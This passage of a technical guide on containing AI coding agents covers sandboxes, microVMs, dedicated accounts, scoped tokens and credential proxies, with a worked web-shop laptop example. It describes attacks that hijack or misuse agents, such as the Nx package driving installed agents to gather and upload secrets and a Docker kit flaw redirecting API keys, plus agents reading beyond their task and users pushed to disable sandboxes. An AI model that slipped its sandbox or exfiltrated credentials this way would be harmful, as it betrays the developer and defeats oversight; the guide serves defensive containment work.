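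GPU access depends on where the driver runs. A process sandbox can use the host's GPU driver directly, which is convenient but exposes a large piece of privileged software to the agent's code. A virtual machine can use only the hardware that the hypervisor presents, and many microVMs have no GPU. This matters to someone who trains models on their workstation, but the web-shop developer can ignore it.

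### What has to be inside the boundary

Claude Code's built-in sandbox uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. It restricts the shell commands the agent runs and every process they start. According to Anthropic, the built-in file tools, MCP servers and hooks still run directly on the host. Codex's sandbox also leaves MCP servers to enforce their own limits.

Suppose the web-shop developer turns on the built-in sandbox and adds rules that hide the cloud credentials file. If a script tries to open the file, the kernel refuses the request. But if the model calls the harness's own file-reading tool, the kernel does not apply this limit, and only the harness's permission rules can block the read. An MCP server that connects to the shop's database also runs outside the sandbox, with whatever access its account has.

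The operator can close the gap by putting the entire Claude Code process inside a boundary. Anthropic's sandbox runtime, a separate program, applies the same Seatbelt or bubblewrap isolation to the whole process, including its file tools, hooks and local MCP servers. Running Claude Code in a container or virtual machine also encloses the whole process. Remote MCP servers stay outside all of these boundaries because they run on another computer.

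The runtime is still in beta. If its default settings file is missing, it starts with a strict built-in policy, so an operator can't assume from a successful start that it has loaded their own rules. If the file exists but is invalid, the runtime doesn't start.

Anthropic considers the built-in sandbox insufficient for fully unattended work, even when auto mode's classifier reviews the agent's actions. It tells operators who turn off all permission prompts to run the agent inside a container, a virtual machine or the sandbox runtime.

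None of this contradicts Anthropic's report that the built-in sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%. That figure measures how many interruptions the sandbox avoided, not how many attacks it stopped. An operator might even be less safe with fewer prompts, if the lost prompts covered tools that the sandbox doesn't restrict.

### How Claude Cowork moved parts of the agent out

The first version of Anthropic's Cowork ran entirely inside a full virtual machine, using Apple's virtualization software on macOS and Microsoft's on Windows. The virtual machine had its own Linux kernel and could access only the folder the user had selected and Claude's settings folder. The user's credentials stayed in the host's keychain.

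In Cowork's first design, the agent loop ran in the guest as an ordinary Linux user. Anthropic contrasts this with Claude Code, where a process outside the sandbox decides for each command whether to apply the sandbox's restrictions. A persuasive injected instruction or a careless approval can lead that process to run a command without them. In the Cowork design, no process outside the guest had the authority to exempt a command.

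Anthropic also planned for an agent that takes over the guest. Two of the design's six main isolation mechanisms operate outside the guest's kernel, so they would still work even if the agent gained full administrator rights inside the guest. The other four depend on the guest, so Anthropic kept them minimal.

Running the agent loop inside the virtual machine proved fragile. If the virtual machine failed to start, the agent couldn't start either, so the user couldn't ask it for help. Anthropic therefore moved the loop to the host and left code execution in the virtual machine. If the virtual machine crashes now, Claude can still respond and help diagnose the problem. Anthropic considers the security impact minimal, because the virtual machine still restricts the files and connections available to any code the agent runs.

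This holds for shell commands and scripts, which can reach no more than before. The loop itself, however, now runs in a process on the host, where it handles text from web pages and documents, some of it possibly hostile. A flaw in the loop, or a tool that it runs on the host instead of in the guest, could affect files that the virtual machine was supposed to protect. The new design also brings back a process outside the guest, which the old one deliberately avoided. Whether that process can grant exceptions depends on how Anthropic wrote it, so the user must now trust its code too.

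Anthropic also moved local MCP servers from the virtual machine to the host. It says that servers inside the virtual machine were harder to audit and broke when the machine's software changed, and that some had to run on the host anyway because they work with other local programs, such as databases. Anthropic now treats these servers like any other software a user installs and lets administrators decide which ones to allow.

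This second move probably exposes more than the first. A local MCP server on the host has the permissions of the account that runs it, and the virtual machine doesn't limit them. If the server can read the whole home directory, an agent confined to one folder can request files from any other folder there. This requires no failure in the guest, because the server is working as intended. The user has to judge each server by what a hostile agent could reach through it.

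According to Kurfürst's *Nejen modely OpenAI se utrhly ze řetězu* (2026), a security firm showed in July 2026 that Cowork could reach files across a Mac user's account that should have been off limits. The firm said Anthropic closed its report as informative without a direct fix, although newer versions of Cowork run in the cloud by default.

### What the products provide

An operator can't assume that a coding agent comes with an isolation boundary. Barbaste and colleagues compared July 2026 releases of eleven harnesses and found that five had no isolation of their own. For Claude Code, they used a circulated snapshot of the source code.

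| Isolation in the harness | Harnesses |
|---|---|
| Its own sandbox for Linux, macOS and Windows | Codex, Gemini CLI |
| A sandbox that the operator has to turn on | Claude Code |
| A container or other environment that the operator selects | OpenHands, Mini-SWE-Agent, Hermes |
| None built in | Mistral Vibe, Pi, OpenCode, Aider, OpenClaw |

Hermes, an open-source harness from Nous Research, can run commands in containers or on remote machines, but if the operator selects local execution, it adds no operating-system isolation. Instead, it checks the command's text, and it blocks a short list of destructive commands even when the operator has turned approvals off. These checks help prevent accidents, but they have the same weakness as Claude Code's text-matching rules.

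The word "sandbox" in a product's code is poor evidence of isolation. In OpenCode it refers to Git worktrees, which are separate working copies of a project. They keep one task's edits apart from another's but don't stop a command from reading the developer's SSH key. OpenCode's default rules also let the agent take most actions inside the project without asking, with a few exceptions such as reading .env files, which often hold passwords and keys.

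Pi's developers deliberately left out isolation because, they argue in the documentation, a partial sandbox inside the harness "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary". The gap in Claude Code's built-in sandbox supports their concern about partial protection. That concern is a reason to run Pi inside a container or a virtual machine, since it otherwise has the full permissions of the operator's account.

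The size or popularity of a product indicates little about how well it is contained. In an earlier edition, Barbaste and colleagues asked whether size explained why the two largest harnesses were also the two with their own sandboxes for all three platforms. The larger sample showed that it did not, since Hermes has about 642,000 lines of code and OpenCode about 578,000, and neither has an operating-system sandbox.

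### Who uses a sandbox, and what gets in the way

Prasakis informally surveyed 80 people, 68 of whom used AI coding agents. Of those 68, 38.2% were using an isolation environment, 10.3% had stopped using one and 51.5% had never used one.

These figures give only a rough idea of wider practice. Prasakis recruited through his own professional network, a start-up community in Zurich and his university, and a third of the agent users worked in security. He expects actual adoption to be considerably lower. But the survey may also have counted some people with a working process sandbox as having none, because seven of the 35 people who had never used an isolation environment said their agent's built-in sandboxing was sufficient.

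Lack of interest was a bigger obstacle than difficulty. Of those who had never used a sandbox, 60% had never considered using one, and only four people had looked into it and found it too hard. Current and former users complained most about setting up their tools again, getting network connections to work and sharing files with the host.

Prasakis built SideKernel to remove these annoyances. When the developer starts it in a project folder, SideKernel launches a new microVM with a small Linux kernel and Claude Code already installed, and connects the folder to it. A proxy on the host adds the Claude credentials to the agent's requests, so they don't have to stay in the microVM. The agent can request other files, but the operator has to approve the transfer outside the sandbox.

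Some of the conveniences weaken the boundary, and Prasakis documents the main ones as accepted risks. The agent can change or destroy anything in the project folder. SideKernel automatically exposes on the host any network service that starts in the guest, so a hostile agent could present a harmful service to the developer's browser. The operator can also save changes to the guest for later sessions, so a careless save could preserve a compromise along with the installed tools.

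Prasakis compared SideKernel with four other microVM sandboxes for macOS in 23 tests based on the complaints in his survey. A product passed a test if it had a built-in way to do a task, such as pasting an image or keeping installed packages after a restart. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes each passed 19 tests, while Microsandbox, SmolVM and Shuru each passed 12.

Prasakis acknowledges that he tested his own product, and he also chose the tests. They measure usability, not security, and SideKernel has had no formal security review. Docker Sandboxes and SideKernel had equal totals but differed in network control, which matters for containment. Docker Sandboxes passed all five network tests. SideKernel passed three, because it didn't log the sites the agent contacts or let the operator allow chosen sites while blocking the rest. Its only network restriction was to block everything except Claude's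 own service. That is a serious limitation for an agent that has to download packages, but the two failed tests lowered SideKernel's total by only two points out of 23.

Both products run Linux guests, so neither is suitable for testing native Mac applications. For that work, a developer would need a Seatbelt sandbox, a full macOS virtual machine or a second Mac.

### A decision rule for the example laptop

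The choice can begin with L, the largest loss the developer is willing to accept. The SSH key, the cloud credentials file and the browser profile could each lead to a loss above it, so all three have to stay outside the boundary, whatever its type. The developer can then choose as follows:

1. **Run the whole agent in a microVM by default.** This is the right choice whenever the agent works unattended, skips permission prompts, or handles packages and text from strangers. The web shop's build downloads libraries from a public registry, so the condition applies on almost any working day.
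2. **Use a process sandbox around the whole agent if the work needs the host itself,** for example to test a Mac application or use the host's GPU. The developer should then stay at the keyboard, block access to the three secrets explicitly, and accept that a kernel flaw could expose them.
3. **Use a separate computer or a cloud session if even a hypervisor flaw would cost too much.** Examining code that is already suspected of being malicious is such a case. The second machine should have none of the developer's usual logins.
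4. **Treat every tool left outside the boundary as part of the agent.** If an MCP server has to run on the host, everything it can reach belongs in A, the set of actions open to the agent. If that brings the possible loss above L, the developer has to restrict the server or do without it.

Under this rule, the web shop would run Claude Code or Codex in a microVM, along with the project folder and any local MCP servers. The shop doesn't need a GPU or Mac-only tools, and the microVM adds a fraction of a second to the start of a session. Claude Code's built-in sandbox can run inside the microVM as a second layer for shell commands, but the sandbox should not be the only boundary.

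## Giving the agent its own restricted identities

An agent inside a microVM still has to sign in to outside services. It fetches code from the Git host, calls the model's provider and may need a test database, and each service grants access according to the identity behind the request. The kernel does the same for files and processes on the machine. So the agent has two identities that need limits: the operating-system account its commands run under, and the credentials, such as keys and tokens, that it uses with outside services.

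### What a borrowed identity gives away

By default, both identities belong to the operator, so any rule strict enough to stop the agent would also stop the developer.

In August 2025, attackers published a malicious version of Nx, an open-source build tool, on the npm package registry. @IT's *手元のAIエージェントを乗っ取る「AI遠隔操作」の手口 開発環境を守る5つの対策*, a Japanese technology article, summarises an analysis of the attack by Docker, the container software company. When a developer installed the package, a script looked for coding agents already installed and signed in, and had them list files that looked like keys, passwords or cryptocurrency wallets. The script then used the GitHub session already open on the machine to upload the files to a public repository in the developer's own account.

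The attackers needed no software flaw or extra privileges because everything ran with the victim's permissions. They also used stolen GitHub tokens to make private repositories public, which exposed secrets that had never been on the victim's computer. GitGuardian, which tracks leaked secrets, counted 2,349 from 1,079 compromised repositories. Docker's explanation is that the agents held the developer's full access and had no narrower identity to switch to. This is convincing, although Docker has an interest in the diagnosis because it sells a sandbox for agents.

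When an agent uses the developer's identity, logs also attribute its actions to the developer. In the Nx attack, the new public repository would appear in GitHub's logs as the victim's own work. Anthropic describes the same problem with hijacked agents, where the log shows only a successful, authorised request. The developer can't cut off only the agent, because revoking a shared key stops their own work too.

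### How Codex got its own accounts on Windows

OpenAI's engineers first tried to build a Windows sandbox for Codex without giving the agent a separate account. Before the sandbox existed, Wiesen recounts, Windows users had to either approve nearly every command, even reads, or let Codex run with no restrictions. The team considered three existing Windows mechanisms.

AppContainer isolates apps whose exact resource needs are known in advance. Codex starts shells, Git, Python, build tools and whatever else a task requires, so nobody could list its needs beforehand.

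Windows Sandbox is a disposable virtual machine with a fresh Windows desktop. Wiesen considers its isolation stronger, but the team wanted Codex to work directly on the developer's own files and tools, and Windows Home doesn't include Windows Sandbox. These objections concern convenience and availability, so they needn't deter an operator willing to set up a virtual machine.

The third option was integrity levels, labels that Windows attaches to processes and files. A low-integrity process can't write to anything with a higher label. Codex could have run at low integrity in a workspace relabelled to match, but every other low-integrity process on the machine could then have written to it.

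Windows ties permissions to a security identifier, or SID, which normally stands for a user, a group or a login session. It also accepts synthetic SIDs, which correspond to no real user. The team's first prototype created one called sandbox-write and gave it permission to write in the workspace, except in a few sensitive folders such as the one that holds Git's settings.

Codex then ran each command with a write-restricted token. A token in this sense is the record of a process's identity and privileges, and this type makes Windows check every write twice. The first check is whether the user's account may write to the location. The second is whether at least one identity on a separate list may do so. Codex's list held three identities: Everyone, the current login session and sandbox-write. In symbols,

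write allowed = U ∧ (E ∨ S ∨ W),

where U means that the user's account has permission, and E, S and W mean the same for Everyone, the session and sandbox-write. On the example laptop, if it ran Windows, the rule would work out as follows.

| Location | The developer's account may write | An identity on the list may write | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | Yes | Yes, sandbox-write | Allowed |
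| Folder with the SSH key | Yes | No | Refused |
| Windows system folder | No | No | Refused |
| Folder open to all users | Yes | Yes, Everyone | Allowed |

The last row describes a weakness. OpenAI's *Windows*, part of the Codex documentation, explains that Codex warns about folders that the Everyone group can write to, because the sandbox can't fully protect them. Removing that permission and running the set-up again fixes the problem.

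Network access was harder to restrict, because adding a Windows Firewall rule to block connections generally requires administrator rights and the team wanted a sandbox that needed none. The sandbox instead relied on environment variables, which are settings a program inherits from the process that started it. Some directed web traffic to a proxy address where nothing was listening, and others made Git's connections fail. Dummy versions of the SSH tools also ran in place of the real ones.

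Wiesen calls this protection advisory. Windows doesn't enforce the proxy setting, so a program follows it only if its author wrote it to do so. Hostile code could ignore it, and some harmless programs with their own networking code would too. By contrast, Windows applies the two-check rule for files to every write the program makes.

So the team returned to the firewall, but no available rule fitted:

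- A rule for the Codex program wouldn't cover the Git and Python processes that it starts.
- A rule for Python would also block the developer's own Python programs.
- A rule for a port or an address would restrict a type of traffic, when the aim was to restrict one group of processes.
- A rule for the user would cut off the developer, because the agent ran under the same account.

Only the synthetic SID distinguished the agent's processes from others. Windows Firewall can match a rule to a token's principal, which is the account the process belongs to, but not to an identity that appears only on the token's restricted list. The agent therefore needed its own account for the firewall to treat it differently.

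The current design creates two local accounts, CodexSandboxOffline and CodexSandboxOnline. Firewall rules block all outgoing traffic from the offline account and don't apply to the online one. Commands still run with a write-restricted token and the same kind of list, but the token now belongs to one of these accounts.

This requires administrator approval once, during set-up. A separate program creates the accounts and the synthetic SID, encrypts the accounts' login details and stores them where the sandbox accounts can't read them. It also creates the firewall rules, or checks them if they already exist. Codex still runs without administrator rights.

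Codex runs as the developer and couldn't reliably start a restricted process under a different account. To run a command, it therefore starts a small helper program as the sandbox user, and the helper creates the restricted token and launches the command.

Separate accounts could also have protected the developer's secrets, but the design removes most of that protection. By default, Windows users can't read one another's profile folders, which normally hold the SSH key, the cloud credentials and the browser profile. OpenAI wanted sandboxed commands to read whatever the developer can read, so the set-up grants the new accounts read access to the developer's profile and to the main system and program folders. Protecting the cloud credentials file therefore still depends on the network limit, which the firewall enforces for the offline account but not for the online one.

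Anyone judging this sandbox also has to check which version is running. OpenAI keeps the older design as a fallback for machines where the set-up fails, for example because someone declined the administrator prompt or company policy forbids new local accounts or firewall changes. The fallback still limits file writes, but it relies on environment variables to restrict network access. OpenAI doesn't recommend it as a long-term configuration for companies.

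### Dedicated accounts on Linux and macOS

On Linux and macOS, Codex can do without extra accounts because bubblewrap and Seatbelt can restrict a single command and its descendants. An operator can still create a dedicated account by hand, which is most useful for a harness that has no sandbox. The steps are similar on both systems:

1. **Create a standard account with no administrator rights.** It should also stay out of groups that grant such rights indirectly. On Linux, membership of the docker group is usually equivalent to full control of the machine.
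2. **Close the developer's home folder to other accounts.** Some systems leave parts of it readable by default, so the developer should check from the new account that the SSH key and the cloud credentials file are out of reach.
3. **Give the agent its own copy of the project.** The developer can fetch its changes through Git after reviewing them. A shared folder also works, but then both accounts need write permission, and each will create files that the other may be unable to change.
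4. **Start the whole harness under the new account with a clean environment.** Otherwise it may inherit tokens from the developer's environment variables or a connection to the developer's SSH agent, the program that holds unlocked SSH keys.
5. **Attach network rules to the account.** The standard firewalls on both systems can match outgoing traffic by the user who owns the connection.

A new account set up this way has no access to the developer's private files until someone grants it. That is stricter than the Codex design on Windows, where the setup deliberately restores read access. The agent also gets an empty browser profile and, on a Mac, its own keychain for passwords.

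The agent's account still shares a kernel with the developer's and can reach services that other programs offer on the same machine. Many developer tools listen on localhost, the computer's internal network address, and accept any local connection. Docker Sandboxes had this problem until November 2026. According to Docker's release notes, one way of fetching code from a sandbox used an unauthenticated localhost port, which exposed the repository and its history to other accounts on the host. Version 0.54.0 replaced the port with a connection restricted to the user who runs the sandbox.

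A dedicated account matters less with a microVM, because the guest contains none of the developer's files except the ones they share. But the hypervisor normally runs under the developer's account on the host, so an agent that escaped the microVM would be running under that account too. Running the microVM under a dedicated account would reduce what an escaped agent could access.

### Narrow, short-lived tokens

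A Git host or cloud provider grants access based on the credential presented, not the laptop account behind the request. The credential is often an access token, a string that carries certain permissions and is unrelated to the Windows tokens above. An agent's token should cover only what the task needs, expire soon, and be revocable without affecting the developer's own access.

One rough measure of exposure multiplies the number of repositories a token opens by the number of hours it remains valid. A token for 40 repositories over 90 days gives

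40 × 90 × 24 = 86,400 repository-hours.

A token for one repository over one hour gives 1 repository-hour. This comparison slightly overstates the short token's advantage, because the agent will need more than one. If the agent received a new token every hour, eight hours a day for 90 days, the total would be 720 repository-hours, still 1/120 of the broad token's total.

Giving a token access to fewer repositories lowers the largest possible loss in the condition max D(a) ≤ L. A shorter lifetime mainly reduces how long a stolen copy remains useful. It does little against a hostile agent that is still running, because deleting a branch takes seconds and the agent will receive the next token on schedule. The measure also ignores which operations the token permits. A token that can only read the web-shop repository is far safer than one that can delete it, although both count as one repository-hour.

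Short-lived tokens only help if the agent can't issue them to itself. The program that requests each new token needs a longer-lived secret, so it has to run outside the agent's boundary. In Cowork, Anthropic keeps the user's credentials in the host's keychain and gives the virtual machine a separate token for each session, with fewer permissions. The user can revoke that token without revoking their own credentials. NVIDIA's *Security And Governance Model* describes a managed workspace for companies that goes further, replacing credentials for each sandbox or even for each call.

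Two flaws in Amazon's AgentCore, a cloud service for running agents, show why giving credentials a short lifetime isn't enough. The software that installs packages for an agent didn't validate package names properly, so a crafted name could run commands in the sandbox. Infosecurity Magazine's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* reports that researchers at the security firm BeyondTrust used the first flaw to read temporary credentials for the sandbox's role (its cloud identity). Amazon's first repair was incomplete, and version 1.18.1 fixed the second flaw.

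Neither flaw breached the Firecracker microVM around the agent. Both required a role that the customer had chosen to attach, and the possible damage depended on what that role was allowed to do. BeyondTrust noted that an attacker's actions could look like normal application activity in the logs. It recommends attaching no role when the code doesn't need cloud access, and a tightly limited one when it does. An attacker could have done little damage to a customer who had followed that advice.

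For the web shop, the developer could replace their own logins with the following credentials.

| Service | What the agent gets | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Git host | A one-hour token for the web-shop repository, limited to working branches | Read other projects, change settings or alter the main branch |
| Cloud account | A role for a test copy of the shop with invented customers | Reach live customer records or rent servers |
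| Package registry | Nothing for public packages, or a read-only token for private ones | Publish a library |
| Model provider | A separate key with a spending limit | Use up the budget of other projects |
| Webmail and payment dashboard | Nothing | Act in either one |

Some services can't issue permissions this narrow. A token may cover every branch in a repository, in which case the developer has to protect the main branch in the Git host's settings.

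### Keeping the secret outside the sandbox

Even a narrow token can leak if the agent holds it. A credential proxy avoids this by adding the secret to a request after the request has left the sandbox. Docker's *Manage credentials* describes how this works in Docker Sandboxes. The developer stores an API key, a secret string that identifies a customer to an online service, in the host's keychain, and the agent gets only a placeholder. When the agent sends a request, a proxy on the host checks that the destination belongs to a known service and writes the key into the request's header.

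Most such requests are encrypted, so the proxy has to decrypt them before it can add anything. Cloudflare's *Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes* (2026) explains one way to do this for the company's hosted sandboxes. Cloudflare creates a certificate authority (an issuer of the certificates that identify websites) for each sandbox and configures the sandbox to trust it. The proxy can then decrypt the sandbox's traffic, add the secret and re-encrypt the request for its real destination. The authority's private key is unique to that sandbox and stays outside it. Secrets are also easy to replace, because the next request uses the new one.

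The proxy prevents the agent from copying the secret but not from using it. Any request the agent sends to an approved service carries the developer's authority. If the stored GitHub token can delete 40 repositories, the agent can delete all 40 without ever seeing the token. Using a credential proxy therefore doesn't justify storing a token with broad permissions.

SSH keys work in a similar way. Docker Sandboxes forwards the host's SSH agent into the sandbox by default, although kits in its newest format have to request the connection. Programs in the sandbox can sign in with a key through the SSH agent but can't read the key itself. While the sandbox runs, a hostile coding agent could sign in wherever the key is valid and the network rules allow SSH connections. The web-shop developer could turn forwarding off and give the coding agent a token for the one repository it needs.

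The documentation lists several ways in which secrets can still reach the wrong place:

- A service may repeat the secret in its reply, for example in an error message. For one type of stored secret, the proxy searches replies and masks any match, but Docker warns that it can't recognise every altered form.
- A configuration can opt out of the placeholder for some sign-ins, and the real token then enters the sandbox.
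- On a Linux machine with no keychain service, the secrets go into an ordinary file. A microVM that doesn't share the folder can't see the file, but any program under the developer's own account could read it.
- The proxy can fetch a secret by running a helper program on the host. Docker tells users to keep such helpers out of folders that the sandbox can write to, since an agent that could alter one could run code on the host.

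Stored service keys are also global by default, so every sandbox on the machine can use them. The developer can restrict a key to one named sandbox, which is better when they trust the agent more in some projects than in others.

### Binding each secret to its destination

A proxy that holds real keys must determine which servers may receive them. Docker Sandboxes did this incorrectly for about eleven weeks in 2026 because of CVE-2026-136998, a flaw involving kits, which are packaged agent configurations. According to Dupuis's *Docker Sandbox Kit Spec*, a kit contains an agent's software, network rules and credential settings. Outsiders can publish kits, and those kits name the servers to which the proxy should send a key.

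From version 0.43.0, released on 15 September, Docker Sandboxes required the developer to approve a third-party kit's request for a credential. It saved the approval with the list of destinations the developer had agreed to. However, when the proxy sent a key, it checked only that some approval existed for the service, then used the destinations in the kit's current version instead of the saved list.

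Suppose K is the list of destinations in the current kit and P is the list that the developer approved. For a request to destination d, the flawed proxy released the key if

the developer had approved the service, and d ∈ K.

The correct rule is

d ∈ K and d ∈ P.

The kit's author can change K with any update, but P changes only when the developer agrees. Because the proxy left out P, the kit's author could choose who received the developer's key.

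Peyton Kennedy, a researcher at the security firm Endor Labs, discovered the flaw and announced it on 30 November 2026 in *CVE-2026-136998*. The Hacker News' *Docker Sandboxes Flaw Lets Malicious AI Agent Kit Updates Steal Developers' API* (2026) describes his test. He approved a kit whose only destination was Anthropic's API, then replaced it with a version that named his test server. The next sandbox started without a new approval prompt, and the proxy sent a dummy key to the test server. The approval remained valid even after he deleted the original sandbox.

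The agent didn't have to escape from its microVM or read the key, so neither the isolation boundary nor the placeholder offered any protection. Network limits didn't help much either, because Kennedy found that an updated kit could add its own server to the sandbox's allowlist without a prompt. The log recorded an allowed connection, but not that the proxy had added a key to it.

Docker, as quoted in Intruder's *CVE-2026-136998* (2026), gives the same cause as Kennedy, saying that the software "recorded approved credential destinations but did not enforce them". An attack worked only if the developer had already approved the service and then started the modified kit. There are no reports of anyone exploiting the flaw. Kennedy tested only the Anthropic integration, but 13 built-in integrations, including OpenAI, GitHub and Google, used the same code.

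Docker rates the flaw 5.6 on CVSS 4.0, a severity scale from 0 to 10, and Kennedy rates it 6.9, partly because they disagree on whether to count harm to the account that the stolen key opens. That harm is most of what matters to a developer deciding what to protect. Someone could run up a large bill with a stolen model key, or alter the shop's code with a stolen GitHub token.

The weakness was visible in Docker's documentation before the repair. An earlier version of Docker's credentials page said there would be a new prompt whenever a kit requested destinations that the approval didn't cover. The same page said that the mere presence of an approval authorised the credential, and that the kit's own rules limited where the credential could go. The proxy worked as the second statement described. An operator who reads such documentation should look for the component that enforces a limit, and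 check that whoever is subject to the limit can't edit that limit.

Docker fixed the flaw on 30 November in version 0.55.0. The proxy must now respect the approved destinations, which are listed separately for API keys and for OAuth, where the user signs in through a browser and the software receives a token. According to IT之家's *请升级：Docker 沙箱曝泄密漏洞，影响 OpenAI、GitHub 等 AI 服务*, a Chinese news report, the new version also treats an approval that lists no destinations as missing. This is a sensible default because an empty list might otherwise mean "anywhere".

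PCQuest advises developers to upgrade, review the permissions of third-party kits and replace any keys that may have leaked. The old logs don't show where keys went, so a developer who ran an updated third-party kit during those eleven weeks can't use them to rule out a leak. Replacing the keys takes less work than trying to find out whether they leaked. Developers can also pin a kit to an exact version so that it can't update without their knowledge.

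Binding a key to one destination doesn't limit what the agent can do there. A key bound to GitHub, for example, still works for every repository it covers, so the narrow scopes in the web-shop table remain necessary. The agent might also use a credential that it wasn't issued, such as an attacker's key planted in a file it reads. Anthropic's proxy for Cowork therefore passes requests to Anthropic's API only if they carry the session's own token.

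### A separate principal or an extension of the user

Giving the agent its own credentials does not settle whether it should be a principal in its own right or an extension of the user that inherits the user's permissions. Anthropic raises this question and suspects the answer may be a blend of the two.

Lens' *Credential Bindings* describes an example of the first approach, for agents that manage Kubernetes, a system for running containers on many machines. Each agent has its own name, and a proxy forwards its requests under that name, with permissions based on the agent's team and project. The tokens last 60 seconds, and the proxy renews them automatically. An administrator can see what each agent did and remove an agent without locking out a person. But for sandboxes on a developer's own machine, the proxy still connects with the developer's certificate, so the agent's separate name depends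 on the developer's access.

The main danger of giving the agent its own identity is that its permissions can exceed those of the people who use it. Suppose the web shop lets the agent change the live site, but hires a junior developer who isn't allowed to. The developer could then change the site by asking the agent, and so could anyone who planted an instruction in something the agent reads. Someone also has to maintain another set of permissions and remove the account when it's no longer needed.

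NVIDIA takes the second approach. In its design, an agent works with a subset of the user's permissions and "not as a separate authority". A delegation record sets out the task, the permitted tools, the duration and the form of approval. If P(user) is what the user may do and P(task) is what the record allows, the agent's permissions are

P(agent) = P(user) ∩ P(task).

The agent can never do more than the person it works for, and it loses access when that person does. The protection depends on keeping P(task) small, because a developer's own permissions are usually far too broad. For example, the operating-system accounts that Codex uses on Windows can write to only a small part of what the developer can change. But their read access is meant to match the developer's, so intersecting the two sets of permissions does not protect secrets from being read.

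These positions are closer than they seem, because an agent's permissions are separate from how its actions are attributed. NVIDIA limits the agent to the user's permissions but still registers each agent and gives each workspace its own identity. A log can then record both the agent and the person behind it. This is probably the best arrangement for most developers, since the agent can't have more permissions than its user and its actions can be distinguished from the user's.

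But services have no agreed way to record both. Anthropic calls for common identity standards and refers readers to a project on AI agent identity and authorization at NIST, the US government's standards institute. NVIDIA's design depends on ODIS, an outside identity specification that NVIDIA describes as not yet stable. For now, an operator has to work with whatever each service supports.

On the example laptop, the developer could register the agent as a separate app or account on the Git host, with access to only the web-shop repository. The agent's pushes would appear under its own name, and the developer could revoke its access without replacing their own SSH key. For the cloud account, a role created from the developer's own account and limited to the test copy would be enough, provided the role's name identifies the agent in the logs.

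## Limiting which files the agent can read and write

A separate account and narrow tokens limit what the agent can do in the developer's name, but the agent still needs files to work on. Write limits protect the host from damage and lasting changes, such as an altered start-up script, while read limits protect secrets. Reads and writes need separate rules because a backup can reverse a bad write but not a disclosure.

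*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao et al., 2026) collects 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. In the 207 that involved actual harm or a demonstrated attack, agents overwrote or corrupted files in 44% of cases, deleted them in 39% and leaked secrets in 17%. The loss was at least partly permanent in 40% of the cases with a known outcome.

These figures are shares of reported cases, so they don't measure how often failures occur. People notice a wiped folder more easily than a copied key, so public reports probably undercount leaks.

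Restricting writes to the workspace would address most of the cases that harmed system files (15% of all cases) or the user's other files (14%). Another 13% involved secrets outside the project, which calls for read limits. The remaining 58% happened inside the project, where the agent has to be able to write. The best protection there is to give the agent a disposable copy of the project.

### Why the keys stay readable by default

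Like Codex's sandbox, Claude Code's built-in sandbox by default lets commands write only in the working directory but read almost the whole computer. Anthropic states that the readable files include the SSH folder and the AWS credentials file.

Letting the agent read most of the disk is convenient because compilers, libraries and settings are scattered across it. In 41 of the reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, the sandbox was a poor fit for the work. For example, it blocked a build or a test suite. Harnesses then offered to rerun the failed command without the sandbox, and repeated offers pushed users to disable it.

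The drawback is that the secrets' safety then depends on the network limit, which doesn't cover what the harness itself sends to the model's provider. An agent can expose secrets this way without being hostile. In one report, an agent that was supposed to find a file in the project searched the entire home directory.

The obvious repair is to forbid the SSH folder and the credentials file by name. But a list of forbidden paths is weaker than a list of permitted ones. Let F be the files that the agent's account could otherwise read, D the forbidden paths and P the permitted paths. The set of readable files R is then

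R = F \ D with a list of forbidden paths, and
R = F ∩ P with a list of permitted paths.

Suppose the developer installs a new command-line tool that saves a login token in the home folder. With forbidden paths, the agent can read the token until someone adds it to D, whereas with permitted paths it can't read the token unless someone adds it to P. The developer also notices a path missing from P within minutes, because a build fails, but a path missing from D causes no error.

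Claude Code can approximate a list of permitted paths by denying reads of the whole home folder and then re-allowing the project. Anthropic gives an example configuration, which has to go in the project's settings file because its relative path means something else in the user's own settings. Several details affect how much it protects:

- Claude Code merges the path lists from every settings file, so an entry in a repository's settings could reopen a path that the developer had closed.
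- A permission rule that denies reading is a better way to block the three secrets than the sandbox setting, because it covers the built-in file tools and Claude Code also merges it into the sandbox's limits.
- If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands without it. The setting `failIfUnavailable` makes it refuse to start instead.

Forbidden paths are still useful alongside permitted ones. NVIDIA combines three rules: a list of files that no approval can unlock, free access inside the workspace except to configuration files, and a few named exceptions, such as one particular SSH key. Where tools need the developer's shell settings, it suggests allowing that read only while the sandbox starts up.

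NVIDIA requires limits on writes but only recommends limits on reads outside the workspace. This ranking relies on network controls, which NVIDIA also requires. On a laptop with keys to a live customer database, read limits deserve the same priority as write limits, because a mistake in the network rules would otherwise expose everything the agent can read.

Zhong and colleagues object that nobody can write a complete policy in advance, because an agent's needs depend on the task. This is a serious problem for a process sandbox on a laptop full of other files. It matters less in a microVM that already contains the compilers and libraries, because the agent then needs few host files besides the project.

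*Names Are Not Objects* (2026) describes a much stricter design, in which the agent can't open even its own workspace directly. A separate program, called a broker, checks and records every read and write. This makes file access somewhat slower in exchange for a record of sensitive-file reads, which ordinary file sharing wouldn't log.

### A copy instead of the live checkout

The safest way to share a project is to give the agent its own clone, a Git copy of the files and their history. *Steerability via constraints* (2026) describes this arrangement for one developer on one laptop. The sandboxed agent can read the host's repository but not write to it, and it clones the repository into its own workspace. At the end of each day, the developer manually fetches the agent's branches, under names that keep them separate from the developer's own.

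A clone doesn't include uncommitted work, so the agent can't destroy it. It also omits the original checkout's hooks, its local Git settings, and files that Git ignores, which often include a .env file with passwords. But it normally includes the full history, so the agent can still read a database password that someone committed two years ago and removed the next day. The developer should replace any such password.

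If the read-only share exposes the developer's whole working folder, it undoes part of this benefit, because the agent can read the ignored .env file there without cloning anything. Sharing a bare repository avoids this problem because it holds only Git's database and no working files.

Git worktrees give weaker separation because they share one repository, even though each has its own working files. When Claude Code runs in a worktree, its sandbox lets commands write to the main repository's shared Git directory so that commits work, but blocks changes to that directory's hooks and configuration. An agent could therefore damage branches the developer uses for other work.

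A separate clone takes some time to set up, because the agent has to install the web shop's libraries again and the developer has to supply test settings to replace the missing .env file.

### Mount modes

A mount makes a host folder appear inside a container or virtual machine. Claude Cowork offers read-only, read-write and read-write-no-delete mounts, and company administrators can restrict which paths users may mount.

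Read-only mounts suit reference material, such as the web shop's product photos. They prevent damage, but the agent can still copy everything it sees.

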